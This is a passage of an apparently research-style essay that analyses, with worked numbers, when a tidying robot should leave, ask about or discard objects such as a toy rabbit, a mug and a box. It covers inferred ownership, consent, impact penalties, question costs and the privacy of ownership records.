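| New rabbit | 0.3 | 40 | −7 | 2.5 | 0 | Ask |
| Mug | 0.7 | 20 | −9 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask |
| Delivery box | 0.02 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0 | Discard |

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described this kind of comparison in an email assistant called LookOut. LookOut estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected value. Two probability thresholds separated the three choices, and users could set them directly.

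The desk also has two such thresholds. For any loss above 6.25 points, asking is better than leaving if P is below 0.8, and better than discarding if P is above 1/(L − 5). The second threshold is about 1% for the worn rabbit, 3% for the new one, 7% for the mug and 20% for the box. A robot that asked only when P was above 5% would make a bad mistake if it put P at 4% for the worn rabbit, because it would throw the rabbit away without asking. Under the proposed rule, a robot that put P at 4% for both the worn rabbit and the box would ask about the rabbit and throw away the box.

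In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same principle with language models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Without any tuning, their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It values an answer by how much the answer should improve its decision. By this measure, a correct answer about the new rabbit is worth 3.5 points to Ana's robot, and one about the box only 0.1.

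### Whose answer counts

The robot has to ask Ben about the mug. If it asks Ana instead, and she tells it to go ahead in half the cases where Ben would mind, the value of asking falls from 0.5 to −4.75, and the robot would do better to leave the mug alone. Even one wrong approval in every 20 cases where Ben would mind is enough to cancel the benefit of asking. The robot therefore needs its estimate of the owner both for P and for choosing whom to ask.

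Expected loss also can't represent Ben's rights. If he would lose only 4 points, discarding the mug would be worth 5 − 0.7 × 4 = 2.2 points, and the robot would throw away something it believed was probably his. The rule therefore needs a separate condition that forbids the robot from discarding an object that probably belongs to somebody else unless that person consents. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in its framework for assistants. Only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change what the agent is permitted to do, so a confident guess that Ben wouldn't mind would not be enough.

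### When the estimates are wrong

For the worn rabbit, asking is only 0.1 points worse than leaving it. A small error could therefore make the agent ask instead, but Ana would keep the rabbit either way. The agent would have to make a much larger error to throw it away.

If the robot starts with a prior of only 2% that the worn rabbit matters, P is 0.084 after the three house moves, and with L at 100 the robot asks. If P is right but the robot sets L at 10, roughly the price of a toy, it leaves the rabbit alone. If it makes both mistakes, it values discarding at 4.16 and asking at 3.58, so it throws the rabbit away. Both mistakes could easily have the same cause, because a robot that sees only an old toy will infer both that nobody wants it and that it is cheap to replace.

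The robot needs to make only one mistake to throw the mug away, which is to judge by location alone and set P at 0.05. The consent condition doesn't prevent this because the robot thinks the mug is Ana's. The new rabbit is safer because, with P at 0.3, the robot discards it only if it estimates the loss at less than about 8 points.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake with the box. If it learns that Ana might send the new rabbit back in the box and raises P to 0.3, asking becomes slightly better than discarding (2.5 against 2). With P at 0.02, the loss would have to exceed 55 for asking to be worthwhile.

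### The same desk under three methods

| Object | Impact penalty | Preference inference for one person | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn rabbit | Same penalty as for the box | Keeps it, given a sensible prior | Leave |
| New rabbit | Same penalty as for the box | Depends almost entirely on the prior | Ask Ana |
| Mug | Same penalty as for the box | Throws it away if Ana says so | Ask Ben |
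| Delivery box | Same penalty as for the rabbits and mug | Throws it away | Discard |

The first column reflects the 81-state desk, where a standard penalty could not distinguish the objects. Preference inference can, but most versions treat everyone in the office as one person. The proposed rule is a form of preference inference that adds owners, so it shares that method's main weakness, that an agent can destroy something when it is confident but wrong.

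An impact penalty can help with that. Suppose the robot puts P at only 0.005 for the worn rabbit. Discarding it is worth 4.5 points and asking is worth 3.975, so the robot throws it away. Now suppose that disposals nobody has approved incur the average attainable utility preservation penalties for this desk, 0.47 for the first object destroyed and 1.29 for the second. The robot still throws away the box, for 4.33 points, but throwing away the rabbit as well would be worth only 3.21, so it asks about the rabbit. This works as long as the robot thinks the rabbit is at least a little riskier to discard than the box. If it were certain that nobody wanted the rabbit, it would throw the rabbit away first and ask about the box.

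The estimates can also improve the other methods. Lindner and colleagues' general formula for impact penalties gives each source of value a weight, which P·L could supply. Zhang and colleagues' questioning robot needs a prior probability that it is allowed to change each thing, and 1 − P could serve as that. Under their stricter principle, the robot also asks about the box, which lowers the score by 0.9 points per box but removes any chance of a mistake about one. That might be worthwhile in a museum but not in a mailroom.

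### Whether the cues transfer

Children use these cues for toys and crayons, but the cues may fail in a folder where programs created most of the files. Some evidence suggests that people extend the same thinking to digital things. *She made it with her friend* (Price, DeJesus and Nancekivell, 2024) found that 160 children aged 5 to 10 considered both digital and physical objects more special if they had a social history, such as being made with a friend. *Data ownership judgments in childhood* (Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori, 2026) reports that children from about age 6 treat the first person to have an idea as its owner, and that by 9 they reason about owners' rights over digital files much as adults do.

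These findings describe how people judge ownership but don't measure how often they are right. If a survey showed that a file's creator owned it only 60% of the time in shared folders, the agent should give little weight there to who created a file. The developmental findings would still have been useful for deciding which cues to measure.

### Stereotypes

Guessing owners from the kind of object and the kind of person can lead to stereotyping. COIN, which takes roles and occupations into account, might assign a toolbox to Bob, the office worker, when it belongs to Mary, the homemaker. A robot relying on that guess might then ask Bob whether to throw out Mary's tools, which is insulting and could lead the robot to discard them without her permission.

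The robot's observations can correct such a guess if the guess isn't too strong. Suppose the robot starts 90% sure that the toolbox is Bob's, then sees Mary oiling the tools, which is ten times as likely if the toolbox is hers. It now puts the probability that the toolbox is Mary's at 53%. If it had started 99% sure, that probability would be only 9%. A designer could limit how far roles can move the estimate, or leave roles out altogether. Leaving them out seems practical, because Hashimoto and colleagues found that COIN needed only about five more questions without them.

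### Records of who touched what

A robot that follows this rule needs a record of where things came from and who has used them, and keeping that record can itself do harm. Children's judgments are a poor guide to avoiding this harm. Roberts reports in *How do kids understand digital privacy?* that children under 6 felt positive about somebody using a GPS device to track them or their belongings. Nancekivell and colleagues note that 5-year-olds already consider it less acceptable to track someone else than oneself, but that children, unlike adults, generally accept tracking others. A robot that learned about ownership from children might also learn that it is fine to log everybody's movements.

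Somewhat older children do have views about who owns information. Nancekivell and colleagues told 90 children aged 5 to 10 about Sally, who gives a computer game some personal facts, such as the street she lives on, and some general ones, such as that houses have kitchens. The children said whether each fact now belonged to Sally, the game or no one. Those older than about seven and a half chose Sally more often for the personal facts than for the general ones, while younger children chose her about equally often for both. A second study asked 128 children aged 5 to 12 who should be in charge of the information, and children made the same distinction from about age 8. But many older children said that the game owned Sally's personal facts, so they did not agree on whether people still own information after sharing it.

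By the older children's standard, "Ana picks up the rabbit most mornings" is Ana's information, and she should decide who sees it. But the people who buy a robot may want its records for other purposes. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* cites research in which roughly half of American parents reported tracking their adolescents' location. A household robot's log would also let parents see what their children did with their belongings.

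One remedy is for the robot to keep its conclusion and delete the evidence, storing "mug: probably Ben's" but not when he drank from it. COOL can revise its estimate of who owns a thing because Huber and colleagues had it keep its observations. A robot that had deleted them could still accept a correction from Ben, but it couldn't discover the mistake on its own. That seems acceptable in an office. Keeping the evidence is less of a problem on a computer, because file systems already record who created and edited each file, though an agent that compiles those records into a profile of each employee creates a record that didn't exist before.

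### Things that nobody owns

The proposed rule counts the expected loss to anyone who would mind, including people who don't own the object. It can therefore protect a wild bird's nest on the windowsill, which a rule based only on ownership would not, and it protects shared things better. For a shared thing, the robot should add up everyone's expected loss. If 30 people use the office kettle, and each has a 50% chance of minding its loss by 2 points, the total is 30 points. Discarding the kettle is then worth 5 − 30 = −25, and asking one person would do little to settle the decision.

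The robot also has to recognise when nobody owns an object and nobody minds what happens to it. Nancekivell and colleagues point out that 4-year-olds understand "no one" as an answer to who owns something. A cleaning robot needs that answer for litter such as candy wrappers, because it couldn't finish its work if it had to name an owner for each one.

The rule is harder to apply to animals. A bird has an interest in its nest but can't answer a question, though a robot could ask somebody who knows about birds. The designer has to make a moral decision about whether the bird's loss counts in L. The rule also doesn't protect something valuable that nobody knows about, such as a rare plant growing in a gutter, because P would be close to zero. An impact penalty would give the plant some protection, since it applies whether or not anyone minds.

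### An owner's right to destroy

Owners may throw away their property, even things they once loved, so a robot that kept rescuing Ana's rabbit from the bin would disrespect her ownership. Preschoolers would be a bad model here too, since they sometimes deny that owners may even modify their own property. Destruction can also be the purpose. Gelman and Echelbarger mention a work of art that became more valuable when the artist had it shredded just after it sold at auction, and a robot that saved the picture would have spoiled the event.

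The rule can handle this if the robot treats a specific instruction as evidence. Suppose Ana points to the worn rabbit and says to throw it away, which she would do with probability 0.02 if she still treasured it and 0.5 if she didn't. P then falls from 0.82 to 0.15. With L at 100, the best choice is to ask whether she means it. If she says yes, the robot should obey without asking again, because the decision is hers, even if its estimate still suggests that she will regret it.

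### Too many questions

The robot asks about two of Ana's four objects. At that rate, it would ask about 250 objects in an office with 500, which would be intolerable. COIN was designed to ask selectively but still asked about most of the objects in its simulated home. Raising the cost of a question in the formula only partly solves the problem. At a cost of 3 points, the robot leaves the mug alone without asking, but it also becomes willing to discard something worth 40 points to somebody whenever P is below about 9%, up from 3%. Busier owners would therefore lose more things, because the formula would give their questions a higher cost.

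Searching for the answer first is better. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. Each agent can search existing records, ask, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some record shows whose mug it is, and that each search finds an existing record half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3. After two failures, the probability that a third search succeeds is only 0.14, because the record probably doesn't exist, and asking Ben starts to look better.

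Wang and colleagues also prove that any method that ranks agents' questions by scoring each one separately will sometimes fail to give the best order for answering them. Their method instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 invented cases, its loss was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18–31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. These reductions assume that all search results and answers are correct, which is optimistic when the question is who owns an object.

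The robot could also avoid many questions by disposing of objects slowly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues value an action partly by what the agent could still do after the user corrected it, and a labelled box by the door would give people time to correct the robot. Suppose Ben passes the door once every five days on average. If only the average wait is known, Turner and colleagues recommend assuming the same chance of a correction at every step, here 1 in 5 each day. The chance that he sees the box within ten days is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.9.

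If the owner retrieves an item they wanted to keep nine times in ten, putting the mug in the box is worth 0.45 points, almost as much as asking, and interrupts nobody. Putting the new rabbit in the box is worth 2.45 points, again almost the same as asking. The worn rabbit should stay on the desk, because even a one-in-ten chance that Ana fails to retrieve it makes putting it in the box about 7 points worse than leaving it.
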